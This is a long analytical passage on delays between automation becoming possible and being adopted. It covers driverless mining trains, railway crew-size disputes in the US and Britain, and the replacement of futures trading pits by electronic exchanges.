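The railway has had accidents too. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reports that on May 13, 2024, a driverless train ran into the back of a stationary one and derailed 22 wagons. The miners' union said that somebody had sent an override command to the wrong train during a recovery, and that repair workers had to flee. Rio Tinto said nobody was near the collision. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reports that the company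 suspended the override procedure but maintained that AutoHaul itself was safe. If the union is right, the accident began when a person stepped in after a breakdown, a kind of situation that main-line trials have yet to cover.

### Capability, cost or permission

Passenger trains on main lines still have drivers mostly because the technology cannot yet replace them. The Dutch trial excluded bad weather and most failures and breakdowns, and its sensors could not match a driver at ordinary speeds. Automation has therefore not yet been shown to be capable of running passenger trains unattended on an open main line.

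That date could be closer than the detection ranges suggest. Drivers can't stop a fast train in time for a person on the track either, and the Australian regulator approved trains with no automatic way of recognizing people between crossings. A passenger railway might argue that fences, crossing sensors and an attendant would make its trains as safe as they are with drivers. That would be harder to argue for lines that pass through towns, and the attendant's wages would offset much of the saving on drivers, as TfL expected on the Underground.

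Thameslink has had automatic driving with a driver aboard since 2018, so cost better explains why it remains uncommon. Before a line can use Thameslink's method, both its track and its trains need ETCS, an in-cab signaling system. The first services to use in-cab signaling on Britain's East Coast Main Line began only in 2026, between Welwyn and Hitchin, according to Network Rail's *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era* (2026). That December, Network Rail announced approval for one more type of train in *Grand Central fleet approval brings digitally-signalled high speed services closer*.

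AutoHaul cost about $550,000 per kilometer. At that rate, automating Britain's main lines would cost about $9 billion. The actual cost would probably be much higher, because British lines have many more crossings and trains, and thousands of stations.

Lack of permission has been the least important reason so far. European rules that came into force in 2023 allow railways to introduce automatic driving to a common specification, according to Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership. Braakman and colleagues say a common standard for trains without staff is still at an early stage. The lack of a common standard may discourage railways from buying equipment they might later have to replace, but it is not yet keeping a finished passenger system out of service.

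## Crew-size rules and guard disputes on main-line railways

No machine has replaced the driver of a main-line passenger train, but machines have taken over much of the work of other people aboard. Diesel engines removed the need to tend a fire, radio devices took over from the crew at the back of American freight trains, and cameras let British drivers close the doors themselves. Each time, railway companies wanted to run trains with one fewer person, and unions said this would be dangerous.

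None of these trains ran unattended, so the comparable lag runs from when a smaller crew could do the whole job to when such crews became permitted or usual. Unions and companies often disagreed about the starting date. Because unions wanted to protect jobs and companies wanted to spend less on wages, what each side eventually accepted is often better evidence than what it said about safety.

### Firemen with no fire

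A steam locomotive needed two people. The engineer drove, while the fireman fed the fire, kept up the steam pressure and made sure the boiler had enough water, because a boiler that ran low could explode. The fireman also watched for signals on the side where the boiler blocked the engineer's view. On a diesel, little of the fireman's job remained except the lookout, though some passenger diesels still had a small boiler to heat the cars.

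In 1937, when American railroads owned few diesels, they signed an agreement with the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen. The agreement required a fireman on diesels hauling through passenger trains and on any other diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels. This cost the railroads little at the time, but within about twenty years diesels were pulling nearly every train in the country.

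The weight limit influenced what manufacturers built. General Electric sold a 44-ton locomotive, which at 88,000 pounds was just under the limit. Even engines this light led to disputes. Emergency Board No. 61's *PEB 061 Report* describes a strike ballot that the union sent to its members on the Pennsylvania Railroad in late 1947, partly over three yard diesels of that weight that the railroad was running without firemen.

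Some states also had full-crew laws, which set the number of people on a train. Arkansas laws of 1907 and 1913 required six people, including a fireman, on many freight trains and switching crews, so a railroad could not remove the fireman from those crews even if the union agreed.

### The arbitration of 1963

The railroads gave notice in November 1959 that they wanted to change their work rules. A presidential commission studied the question for thirteen months and concluded that firemen were unnecessary except on passenger trains, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963). The commission proposed eliminating most of the jobs by not replacing firemen who left, and compensating junior firemen who had to go sooner. Management agreed to negotiate on those terms, but the unions refused.

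When a national strike looked likely in the spring of 1963, President Kennedy appointed another panel, Emergency Board No. 154. Its *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1963), dated May 13, lists five unions in the dispute. The panel did not settle the dispute either, and on August 28 Congress passed a law requiring arbitration. The *PEB 177 Report*, by a later emergency board, called it the first such law in the nation's history.

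The arbitrators ruled that November that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels were "not necessary", Time reported. They kept 10 percent of the jobs for unusual situations and let the other 90 percent disappear through attrition, according to a court opinion in *Bangor and Aroostook R.*, one of the many lawsuits that followed.

Attrition is a slow and expensive way to abolish a job. If one fireman in twenty left each year, half would still be at work after about fourteen years, and the railroads would pay an average of 20 years' wages for each job they had agreed was unnecessary. If one in ten left each year, the average would be 10 years. Dismissing all the firemen at once would have saved far more, but the railroads had already tried for four years to get any change and failed.

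### Was the fireman there for safety?

The union argued on safety grounds that a second person could watch the track and take over if the engineer collapsed. The railroads replied that on freight trains the head brakeman already rode in the cab and could do both, which was a good answer for the trains where he did ride there. The commission made an exception for passenger trains, whose conductor and brakemen rode back in the cars. This suggests that it took the lookout argument seriously where nobody else could do the job.

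The settlement's reliance on attrition also counts against the safety argument. Attrition protects the people who hold the jobs, but a freight train that needed a fireman to be safe would still need one after that fireman retired. Arbitrators who believed that firemen prevented many accidents would hardly have let retirements decide which trains had one.

The unions' reasons for refusing attrition are less obvious. Attrition would have protected every current fireman, but the firemen's union would have lost dues and bargaining power as its members left. The job was also the usual way to train as an engineer. In 1969 the union merged with three others to form the United Transportation Union, which had less reason to defend one disappearing craft.

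The firemen's union challenged the award, and federal judge Holtzoff (1964) rejected the challenge within weeks in *225 F.Supp. 11*. But the award could last only two years, and after it expired in 1966 the union tried to get the jobs back. Judges were still working out what the expiration meant three years later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company* (1969).

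Congress had also left state crew laws in place. California voters repealed their state's requirement for firemen in 1964, but Arkansas kept its laws, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1968. The Court found the evidence on safety mixed and said that the legislature should weigh it.

The railroads and the new union settled in 1972, again agreeing to cut the jobs by attrition. That was 35 years after the original agreement and almost nine years after the arbitrators had called the jobs unnecessary. A labor agreement caused the delay, and state laws prolonged it in some places. It ended only after the railroads agreed to keep paying the workers whose jobs were no longer needed.

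### From five people to two

Railroads reduced the rest of the crew in much the same way. The average American freight crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Technology helped railroads make these cuts. In the 1980s, for example, they replaced the caboose, where part of the crew had ridden to watch the train, with a device on the last car that transmits brake pressure by radio.

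From the late 1970s, unions accepted smaller crews in return for extra pay for those who remained and a promise that the railroads would cut existing brakemen's jobs only through attrition. The railroads shared some of the savings with the people who could have blocked the change.

The remaining crew was an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who is in charge of the train, keeps track of its cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In 2014 the railroad BNSF reached a tentative deal with part of the conductors' union to run some trains with only an engineer aboard, but the members voted it down. There was no federal rule on crew size at the time. Labor agreements, supported by laws in a few states, kept conductors on the main lines of the largest railroads.

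### A federal rule, abandoned and revived

BNSF's plan relied on positive train control (PTC), which uses radio and satellite positioning to stop a train before certain accidents. It guards against collisions between trains, excessive speed, entry into work zones and movement through switches left in the wrong position. In 2008 Congress required railroads to install it on certain lines, and they finished at the end of 2020. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, identified eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC does not perform.

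The campaign for a two-person rule gained force after July 2013, when a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The FRA proposed a rule in 2016, though it admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. In 2019 it abandoned the proposal for that reason and tried to stop the states from making their own crew-size rules.

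A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021. The court held that the FRA had not addressed the safety concerns that commenters raised or justified overriding state laws. By then several states, including California, required two-person crews, and Ohio joined them in 2023. The FRA proposed a federal rule again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them favorable. It issued the final rule in April 2024.

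The rule requires two people on most trains but lets railroads run with one under certain conditions:

| Operation | What the railroad must do to use one person |
|---|---|
| Smaller railroad that had run this way for at least two years by June 2024 | Notify the FRA, adopt safety procedures and fit an alerter |
| Smaller railroad starting to run this way, without the most hazardous cargo | The same, before it starts |
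| Smaller railroad starting to carry the most hazardous cargo this way | Submit a risk assessment and get FRA approval |
| One of the largest freight railroads, with any cargo | Submit a risk assessment and get FRA approval |

An alerter sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for a set time, and then stops the train. The FRA can approve an application only if it finds that a one-person crew would be at least as safe as a two-person crew. In *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions*, Luczak quotes Railway Age's editor, who thought this requirement made one-person trains extremely difficult, if not impossible. These exceptions are for one-person crews, so apart from remote-control operations, the rule doesn't provide a way to run a train with nobody aboard, like Rio Tinto's.

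### How strong is the safety evidence?

In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), the FRA said it lacked the data to put a value on the rule's benefit. It specifically expected the rule to make only one kind of accident less likely, in which a train runs on after its engineer has collapsed. It justified acting "even if the type of accident foreseen has not yet occurred".

An alerter prevents that accident without a second person. Federal rules already required alerters on locomotives that travel faster than 25 mph, so a second person would help mainly on slow trains on small railroads, which the crew-size rule allows to run with one person anyway. Preventing this kind of accident is therefore a weak reason for keeping a conductor on a main-line train.

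The FRA also pointed out that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose 41 percent, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. But nearly all trains had at least two people aboard throughout that period, so the figures can't show that one-person crews are less safe. If anything, they show that a second person does not prevent many of these errors.

The best-known accidents are also inconclusive. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. Unions later cited the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, which released toxic chemicals, in their campaign, but that train had three people aboard. The FRA cited a North Dakota collision between two trains, one with a crew of two and the other with a crew of three. It thought one of the crews had limited the fire afterward better than a lone engineer could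 have.

The case for a second crew member is strongest in emergencies. Some American freight trains are nearly 3 miles long, so a walk to the far end takes about an hour. A lone engineer would have to leave the locomotive to inspect a damaged car, set hand brakes or separate the train to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing. One former engineer told the FRA about a small child on the track who ignored the horn and bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and got the child's attention in time.

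Such stories show that a conductor can save lives, but not how often. They also don't show that the conductor must ride on the train. The large railroads have proposed conductors who travel by road and cover several trains. Someone in a truck might reach the back of a long train faster than a person on foot, but could not have helped that child.

The railroads' evidence is also weaker than it may sound. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have been operating safely. Most of them work on small railroads, often with short, slow trains, so their record is little evidence of how safely one person could run a 3-mile train on a busy main line.

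Even a fair comparison would need data from a lot of traffic. At the 2022 rate, 10 million train miles would produce about 13 accidents from human error, and chance alone could make the number 7 or 20. A 30 percent higher risk would add only four accidents, which could easily go unnoticed. Over 100 million miles, it would add 40 to an expected 134 and would be hard to miss. The lack of evidence against one-person crews is therefore about what we would expect whether they were as safe as larger crews or moderately more dangerous.

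### The rule in court and in Congress

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and on August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The majority decided that the FRA had acted reasonably on the evidence it had, but did not find that two people are safer than one. Quoting an earlier case, it also decided that a safety regulator may act before accidents happen.

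Judge Branch, dissenting, objected that the FRA had reversed its 2019 view while relying on largely the same research. She also criticized its cost estimate of $6.6 million over ten years, which left out conductors' wages because railroads could avoid that expense by getting approval. Yet the FRA's lawyers told the court that they expected two-person crews to remain the norm. If so, leaving out the wages greatly understates the rule's cost.

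The unions want to protect jobs and the railroads want to spend less on wages, but neither motive proves the other side right about safety. Politicians had interests too. The Trump administration defended the two-person crew rule it had inherited from President Biden, and in May 2026 Trump backed a bill that would write the requirement into law. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that a Republican-led House committee added the measure to a highway bill by 54 votes to 11 as Trump sought union support for the midterm elections.

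The conductors' union wants a statute because a later administration can reverse a regulation, as SMART-TD's *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act builds momentum* explains. Railroads say the whole safety bill would cost them billions, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. The highway bill was still a proposal in July, when the National Association of Counties analyzed it (NACo, 2026).

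The two-person crew gained legal protection in 2024, just as the technology to do without it has improved. Before then, labor agreements were enough to keep conductors on main-line trains, so the rule did not cause the earlier delay. But it makes any future delay harder to end, because a railroad that buys out its conductors must now also persuade the regulator.

### Who closes the doors in Britain

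British freight trains, which are much shorter, have long run with only a driver. The British dispute has been about guards on passenger trains, who traditionally closed the doors, signaled the driver to leave, looked after passengers and protected the train after an accident. In driver-only operation, the driver checks the doors using mirrors or cameras and then closes them. The train may still carry other staff, but it can run without them.

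British Rail introduced driver-only passenger trains between Bedford and London in 1983, after new electric trains had stood idle for months while the company and the unions argued about guards. More routes followed, and by January 2017 about a third of British trains ran with the driver in sole control, according to the operator's chief executive, quoted in City A.M.'s *Southern rail driver-operated doors*. For suitable trains and stations, driver-only operation was therefore both possible and permitted by the early 1980s.

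The largest recent dispute began in 2016 on Southern, a network of commuter lines south of London. Its parent company, Govia Thameslink Railway, wanted drivers to take over operating the doors on more routes and guards to become "on-board supervisors". Guards in the RMT union began striking that April. Drivers in another union, ASLEF, joined in December and brought the network almost to a halt.

The Office of Rail and Road, the rail safety regulator, inspected the new method and concluded in *GTR* (2017) that it was legal and could be safe with suitable equipment, procedures and competent staff. Rail Technology Magazine's *ORR joins RSSB in saying DOO services can be operated safely* notes that RSSB, the industry's own safety body, had reached a similar conclusion the year before.

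ASLEF's leader objected that "can be safe" did not mean "is safe", and he had a point, because some stations had not yet reached the minimum lighting level. The company promised that until they did, it would either not use the method there or have station staff see the trains off. An inspector who rode in the cab between Horsham and Bognor Regis found the camera pictures adequate but uneven, and wanted the lenses cleaned more often. The company also had to provide extra staff at crowded platforms when the driver's view might be blocked.

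The method also had an advantage over guards, who could not watch the platform as the train pulled out unless they worked from a driving cab. The company had tested leaving the driver's screens on until the train reached about 4 mph. The gain is small, because a train accelerating at 0.5 m/s² reaches that speed in under four seconds, after moving about 3 meters. A driver looking at the screens could also miss a signal, but the company assessed that risk and judged it worth taking.

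These findings cover only how safely trains leave stations. They don't estimate how much a second trained person helps after a crash, during an assault or when a passenger in a wheelchair needs a ramp. The unions had a stronger case on these points than on the doors. But these are reasons to have a second person aboard, whether or not that person closes the doors.

### What the guards stood to lose

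Southern had promised to keep its guards employed without cutting their pay, so immediate job losses can't explain the strikes. But the guards could still lose bargaining power and, later, jobs. If a train can't leave without a guard, the company must always provide one, and a guards' strike stops the service. If the driver closes the doors, the company can run the train when the supervisor is absent and may later decide not to replace supervisors who leave. The RMT had good reason to resist the change even if it believed the cameras were safe.

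The drivers settled in November 2017, after rejecting two earlier offers. They accepted a 28.5 percent raise over five years and a promise of a second trained person on the affected trains except in certain circumstances. The regulator's report, published ten months earlier, had not ended the strikes. The cameras had hardly changed since then, so the drivers probably settled because of the pay and the promise.

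Southern's unusual contract may have prolonged the dispute. The government collected the fares and paid the company a fee, so the company lost much less revenue from strikes than an ordinary operator would have. The government also publicly supported the change. The transport secretary, Chris Grayling, said there were "no grounds for the strike", according to CIHT's *Rail unions reject train operation review* (2017).

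ScotRail and the RMT reached a different compromise in 2016. On newly electrified routes, the driver would open the doors and the guard would close them. This gave each side something it wanted, since it saved a little time at each stop and kept the guard essential. It is hard to defend as a safety measure, because closing the doors is the dangerous part and drivers elsewhere were already doing it with cameras.

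Britain still has both systems. In late 2022 the train companies offered the RMT a national pay deal that included more driver-only operation, and the union refused. The deal it accepted a year later dropped that condition. Since 2025 the government has been taking the remaining private passenger operators in England into public ownership, which makes ministers more directly responsible for the cost of guards and strikes. They have so far shown little interest in reopening the question, and they asked for no changes to working practices when they settled a long pay dispute with the drivers in 2024.

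## Trading floors after electronic trading

Railway unions could delay smaller crews by striking or by holding a company to its contract. Floor traders at the futures exchanges had more direct power because many of them owned part of the exchange. They traded futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. They used open outcry, trading by voice and hand signals while standing in a pit. Computers could match most of their trades by about 1990, but Chicago kept most of its futures pits open until July 2015.

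On an electronic exchange, a computer does the matching, which means finding who will trade with whom and at what price. Staff monitor the system, much as a control room monitors a driverless metro line, but nobody supervises each trade. People still decided what to buy and sell, although many later gave that job to computers too.

### How a pit and a computer match orders

A broker in a pit called out a price and quantity and repeated them with hand signals. Anyone in the pit could answer, and the best price won. If several traders offered the same price, the trade usually went to whoever caught the broker's attention. Morrison (2015), who collected former floor traders' memories for the industry's trade association, heard that height and a loud voice helped. One trader hired voice coaches, and another wore a cow-patterned jacket.

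Traders in the pits sometimes misheard each other. Two people might both believe they had bought the same order, or a buyer and a seller might disagree about the price. In *Farewell open outcry*, Smith (2021) lists these disputes among the inefficiencies that became hard to ignore once people could compare pit trading with electronic trading.

An electronic exchange keeps a list of waiting orders, the order book. Under the most common rule, price-time priority, the best price trades first, and the earliest order goes first among those at the same price. Suppose three people are waiting to sell:

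| Seller | Time of order | Contracts for sale | Lowest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10:00:01 | 5 | 101 |
| Ben | 10:00:02 | 10 | 100 |
| Carla | 10:00:04 | 5 | 100 |

A buyer now orders 12 contracts at up to 100. The computer sells this buyer all ten of Ben's and two of Carla's. Ann was first in line but wants a higher price, so she sells nothing. If a second buyer then orders six contracts at up to 101, the computer sells them Carla's last three at 100 and three of Ann's at 101, for an average price of 100.5.

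The second buyer paid more because few contracts were left at 100. In a liquid market, many orders are waiting near the current price, so a buyer can trade more before the price moves. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will accept, is also usually narrower. Traders therefore care a great deal about how many other people use the same market.

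### When computers could do the job

Large investors could trade American shares with one another by computer from around 1970, and the Toronto Stock Exchange began matching some orders automatically in 1977. New Zealand opened a screen-based futures exchange in 1985. Germany's Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), which never had a floor, began trading in Frankfurt in January 1990.

DTB soon handled about a third of the trading in one of Europe's busiest futures contracts, so its system could cope with more than a small market. Pirrong (1996), cited in *The Effect of Pit Closure on Futures Trading* (Gousgounis and Onur, 2016), compared trading in that contract on DTB and on the rival London floor. He found that bid-ask spreads were similar and that the electronic market was more liquid. About 1990 is therefore a reasonable capability date for standard futures contracts, although orders that combined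 several contracts remained difficult for much longer.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) approved an electronic system for after-hours trading in 1987, and the system, Globex, opened on June 25, 1992. It ran at night, when the pits were closed. WatersTechnology's *Globex Finally Goes Live As CME Plans New Floor* reports that it started on 145 screens in the United States and 65 overseas, and that neither its officials nor its users expected it to replace open outcry. As the headline indicates, CME was also planning a new trading floor.

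### Why traders stayed on the floor

A trader gains little by moving to a better system that nobody else uses. Suppose the spread is one tick (the smallest possible price change) on a busy screen and two ticks in a busy pit. While the screen is nearly empty, its spread might be four ticks, so the first person to leave the pit would pay twice as much to trade. Traders may therefore all stay in the pit even if they would all prefer a busy screen.

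Traders also gather at particular times. In *Why do Pit-Hours outlive the Pit?*, Ozturk, van der Wel and van Dijk (2015) studied ten years of trading in 30-year US Treasury futures and found that most of it still took place during the pit's opening hours, even after the pit was no longer a liquid market. Traders could have used the screen at other times, but they expected to find each other during pit hours.

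Ownership gave floor traders a reason to keep the trading floor open and the votes to do it. At the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE), "A" shares carried both ownership and the right to trade, according to The Independent. In Chicago, families passed exchange seats from one generation to the next. In a hypothetical exchange, 600 members would each lose £50,000 a year if the floor closed, and 400 would each save £100,000. Closing it would gain the members £10 million a year overall, but they would vote against it by 600 to 400. Outside shareholders would have no floor income to protect.

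In early 1999, for example, members of the Chicago Board of Trade, CME's older neighbor, voted down an alliance with Eurex, DTB's successor, although their directors had approved it. Similarly, Stanislas Yassukovich, who chaired a pan-European exchange for small companies, said in *Battle of the bourses* (Callaway, 1998) that shareholders would have forced Europe's exchanges to merge if they had owned them.

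The members' fears for their jobs were reasonable. Gousgounis and Onur, at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, identified 72 people who traded for themselves in the pit for ten-year Treasury futures. After the pit closed in 2015, 62 of them disappeared from the trading records, as did all ten such traders in lumber futures. Some may have returned under new identification numbers, but the researchers found no evidence that pit traders had switched to electronic trading.

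The floor also had a practical advantage over anonymous screens. Traders in a pit could see whom they were dealing with, which helped protect them from trading with someone who knew more. Gousgounis and Onur cite research on German shares in which this protection made the floor more competitive for stocks that few people traded.

The pits also had an advantage in complex orders. Someone who holds a contract that is about to expire often wants to sell it and buy the next one at a fixed difference in price. If the trader does this in two steps, prices may move in between. A broker in a pit could negotiate both parts together, even in unusual proportions. In 2015 some Treasury brokers said that Globex still could not readily handle such orders. They had some evidence for this, since on days when many traders were replacing expiring contracts, the pit's share of these combined trades approached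 80 percent, while its share of all Treasury futures trading was about 13 percent at most.

### The contest for the Bund

LIFFE and DTB competed for futures on the Bund, the German government's ten-year bond. According to Euromoney's *Future exchanges sorry Liffe says DTB*, the contest began in November 1990, and LIFFE dominated it for years. Richard Sandor, an economist who had worked at the Chicago Board of Trade, recalls in *From the Pit to the Box* that DTB had about 35 percent of the market, thanks to support from German banks. In mid-1997 a board member of its parent company told Euromoney's *Future Exchanges* that DTB had been gaining 2 percent a month for the past year. Then the market moved much faster:

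| Period | LIFFE's share of Bund futures |
|---|---|
| Mid-1997 | 60 to 75 percent, depending on the source |
| February 1998 | 39 percent |
| March 1998 | About 30 percent |
| April 1998 | 19 percent |
| June 1998 | About 10 percent |

*Liffe cuts fees as battle with Frankfurt escalates* (Paterson, 1998) gives the February figure, and The Independent gives those for March and April. On Friday, June 5, LIFFE's Bund traders bowed their heads for the expiry of the June contract. The Independent reported that they traded about 31,000 of the next contract that day, mostly to replace expiring ones, while DTB traded more than 270,800.

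LIFFE tried to compete by cutting its fee from 42p to 25p per contract on each side of a trade from April 1, 1998, which saved traders 34p on a purchase and a later sale. But one tick on the Bund contract was worth 25 marks, or roughly £8, so a trader who got a price one tick better in Frankfurt gained more than twenty times what the fee cut saved. LIFFE's market share fell by about 11 percentage points in the month the cut took effect.

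*Outcry over Germans' offer to Liffe members* (Patterson, 1998) reported in April that DTB was offering LIFFE's members six months' free use of its screen-trading system, including a terminal. The offer reduced the risk of moving early, because a London firm could keep its people in the pit while it tested DTB's market.

Access from London was probably more important than fees. A European directive that took effect in 1996 let exchanges put terminals in other member states without a separate license in each. Sandor describes electronic access for traders in London as the first step in DTB's campaign. Without it, London firms would have had to send their orders through somebody in Germany. DTB's matching system had already been running for years, so a lack of capability does not explain the timing well. Improvements to the software may still have helped, and so may the approaching launch of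 the euro, which led investors to expect trading to concentrate in fewer exchanges.

The speed of the final switch fits the idea that traders stay where others trade. As LIFFE lost customers, its pit became a worse place to trade, which gave the remaining customers a reason to leave. The same tendency to stay where others trade had let LIFFE hold most of the market for seven years against a system that was about as good. A gradual improvement in technology would be less likely to produce years of slow change followed by a collapse within a few months.

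LIFFE kept its lead in short-term interest-rate futures for a while. A spokesperson credited open outcry and said that the Bund contract was much simpler and better suited to the electronic systems of the time. But by March 1998 LIFFE had decided to build its own electronic system and run it alongside the pits. It moved its contracts in stages, though each pit could empty very quickly, and Scott Shellady, who traded in London, told Morrison that the exchange switched overnight in 2000. Ten years passed between the capability date and the end of open outcry at LIFFE, and competition for the Bund contract did much to end the delay.

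LIFFE's delay in moving to electronic trading lost its owners money. By mid-1998 its "A" shares were reportedly selling for £50,000 or less, down from more than £100,000 a few months earlier. Members could vote to keep their own exchange from replacing the floor with computers, but they had no say over electronic trading at the rival exchange in Frankfurt. Sandor argues that electronic trading led American exchanges to convert from member-owned clubs to public companies, which would make outside ownership as much a result of electronic trading as a cause of it.

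### Chicago's slower switch

Chicago's exchanges moved more gradually. CME first allowed electronic trading during floor hours in September 1997, for a new, smaller version of its stock-index contract. It added Eurodollars, its main interest-rate contract, in July 1999 and currencies in April 2001, according to Mondo Visione's *CME Celebrates 10th Anniversary of Globex Electronic Trading* (2002). The first product to trade electronically by day therefore had no pit of its own to replace, just as the first unattended metro lines had no drivers to replace.

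New products were also easier to launch on a screen. CME Group (2012) noted that a new contract in a pit needed customers almost immediately because a few traders had to earn a living from it. On a screen, traders could quote prices automatically for many products at once and wait for business to develop.

CME (2004) reported that the electronic share of its volume rose from 42 percent in the third quarter of 2003 to 52 percent in the second quarter of 2004 and 61 percent in the third. That makes 2004 a reasonable adoption date, 14 years after the capability date. Permission to trade Eurodollars electronically during the day took nine of those years, and customers took about five more to move most of CME's volume to electronic trading.

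Competition also forced the New York Mercantile Exchange, the main American market for oil futures, to allow electronic trading alongside its pits. Its former chairman, Richard Schaeffer, told Morrison that otherwise the all-electronic Intercontinental Exchange "would have had our lunch". Another former trader on its executive committee recalled that this rival was gaining market share every day.

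Lower trading costs on the screen made it hard for the pits to recover. Peterson (2015), in *How Will Closing the Trading Pits Affect Market Performance?*, compared the costs for grain futures. Exchange fees for buying and later selling one contract were $1.30 in the pit and $3.78 on the screen. But a spread of two ticks, worth $12.50 each, had been good in the heyday of the pits, while most electronic contracts had a spread of one. A customer who bought one contract and sold it immediately would lose $25 to a two-tick spread in the pit and $12.50 to a one-tick spread on the screen. With fees, the totals are $26.30 and $16.28. Peterson counts the tick on both the purchase and the sale, which doubles the saving from the narrower spread, but the screen is cheaper either way.

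Some rules had also favored the pits. The pit's share of corn futures trading dropped sharply around July 2012, when CME began counting electronic trades toward the official daily price. Brokers had apparently sent some orders to the pit because its trades determined that price, not because it was a better place to trade.

By February 2015 open outcry accounted for only 1 percent of CME's futures volume, and the company announced that it would close most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York. Some floor traders asked the CFTC for a 90-day review, arguing that the closure would hurt users of Treasury and Eurodollar futures, but the CFTC declined to delay the plan. The pits closed on July 6. The pit for S&P 500 futures stayed open, as did those for options (Zillman and Burdette, *Photos*, 2015). Most trading had already become electronic by 2004, so the eleven years that followed are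 not part of the lag to adoption. Like AT&T's last manual exchange, the 2015 closure marks only the end of the old method.

### Did closing the Chicago pits raise costs?

If the pits had still been useful, trading should have become more expensive when they closed. Gousgounis and Onur tested this with the CFTC's records of individual trades from 2012 through 2015. They compared the price of each electronic trade with the average over the previous five minutes. If cattle had averaged 150.00 cents a pound and a buyer paid 150.03, the cost was 0.03 cents a pound, or 0.02 percent. They then looked at prices five to ten minutes later. If these averaged 150.01, a third of the cost reflected a lasting change in price, and the rest was what the buyer paid to trade immediately.

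The livestock pits are the most interesting test because they stayed busy longer. They handled as much as 40 percent of trading early in the period, while the corn pit handled less than 5 percent shortly before the announcement. Gousgounis and Onur (2016) found no definite effect on costs in most markets. Costs appeared to rise in lumber futures and for combined Treasury trades on days when contracts were expiring, but the Treasury figures came from only a few days.

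The journal version, *The effect of pit closure on futures trading* (Gousgounis and Onur, 2018), reports that electronic trading costs appear to have risen for livestock futures and fallen for Treasury futures. This gives some support to defenders of the livestock pits. But cattle prices also fell sharply in late 2015, and trading usually costs more when prices are unstable. The 2016 measurements covered only electronic trades, so they could not show whether former pit customers paid more or less after moving.

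Other evidence favors automation in general. Gousgounis and Onur cite Jain (2005), who examined the leading stock exchanges of 120 countries and found that electronic trading made markets more liquid and reduced companies' cost of raising money. This finding does not rule out that floors had some value for livestock or unusual orders.

### The New York Stock Exchange without its floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) provided a cleaner test when it closed its floor on March 23, 2020, because of COVID-19, and kept trading electronically. About 80 percent of its volume was already electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). On the floor, brokers had handled orders for clients, and designated market makers had a duty to keep trading orderly in particular shares. During the closure, the market makers could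 work remotely, but the floor brokers could not trade.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared changes in NYSE shares with changes in similar shares on Nasdaq, which had no trading floor, and attributed only the difference to the closure of the NYSE floor. They found that spreads widened and pricing errors grew without the floor. Pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 percent, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. An error of 10 cents would have become 10.2 to 10.6 cents, an increase that one investor would hardly notice but that adds up over billions of shares.

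The comparison depends on the two groups of shares responding similarly to everything else that happened in March 2020, but NYSE and Nasdaq companies tend to be in different industries, which the pandemic affected unequally. Brogaard and colleagues therefore also studied two partial reopenings. About 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on May 26, and some market makers followed on June 17, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*. From the differences between the reopenings, Brogaard and colleagues concluded that meeting in person helped people pass on information that algorithms lacked.

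Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found nearly the opposite for the closing auction, in which the exchange collects orders and trades them all at one price at 4:00 p.m. Most investors had to submit orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could enter or cancel theirs until ten seconds before the close. The exchange's published preview of the auction also left out floor brokers' orders until 3:55.

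While the NYSE floor was closed during the pandemic, the preview of the closing auction became much more accurate. The matched volume it showed at 3:55 p.m. rose from 56 to 84 percent of the final total, and the gap between its price and the final price shrank by about 31 percent. Nasdaq's auctions did not change significantly, and the NYSE's improvements disappeared when the floor reopened. This reversal makes it unlikely that the pandemic alone caused the improvements.

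These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Brogaard and colleagues looked mainly at the cost and accuracy of trading, while Hu and Murphy looked at how well the public could predict the closing auction. But some disagreement remains, because an early version of the Brogaard paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the greatest harm around the opening and closing auctions. Hu and Murphy's result also partly reflects the exchange's rules. Closing the floor removed both the brokers and their special deadline, but the exchange could have ended that privilege without removing the brokers.

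The exchange had a financial interest in the floor. Hu and Murphy estimated that the brokers' late orders brought it $52 million to $101 million in extra fees in 2018. The exchange's own researchers reported wider spreads during the closure, but they compared the weeks before and after without a control group, while the whole market was in turmoil. None of these studies found that the market needed a floor to function, and it ran without one for two months during some of the most difficult trading conditions in decades.

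### The floors that remain

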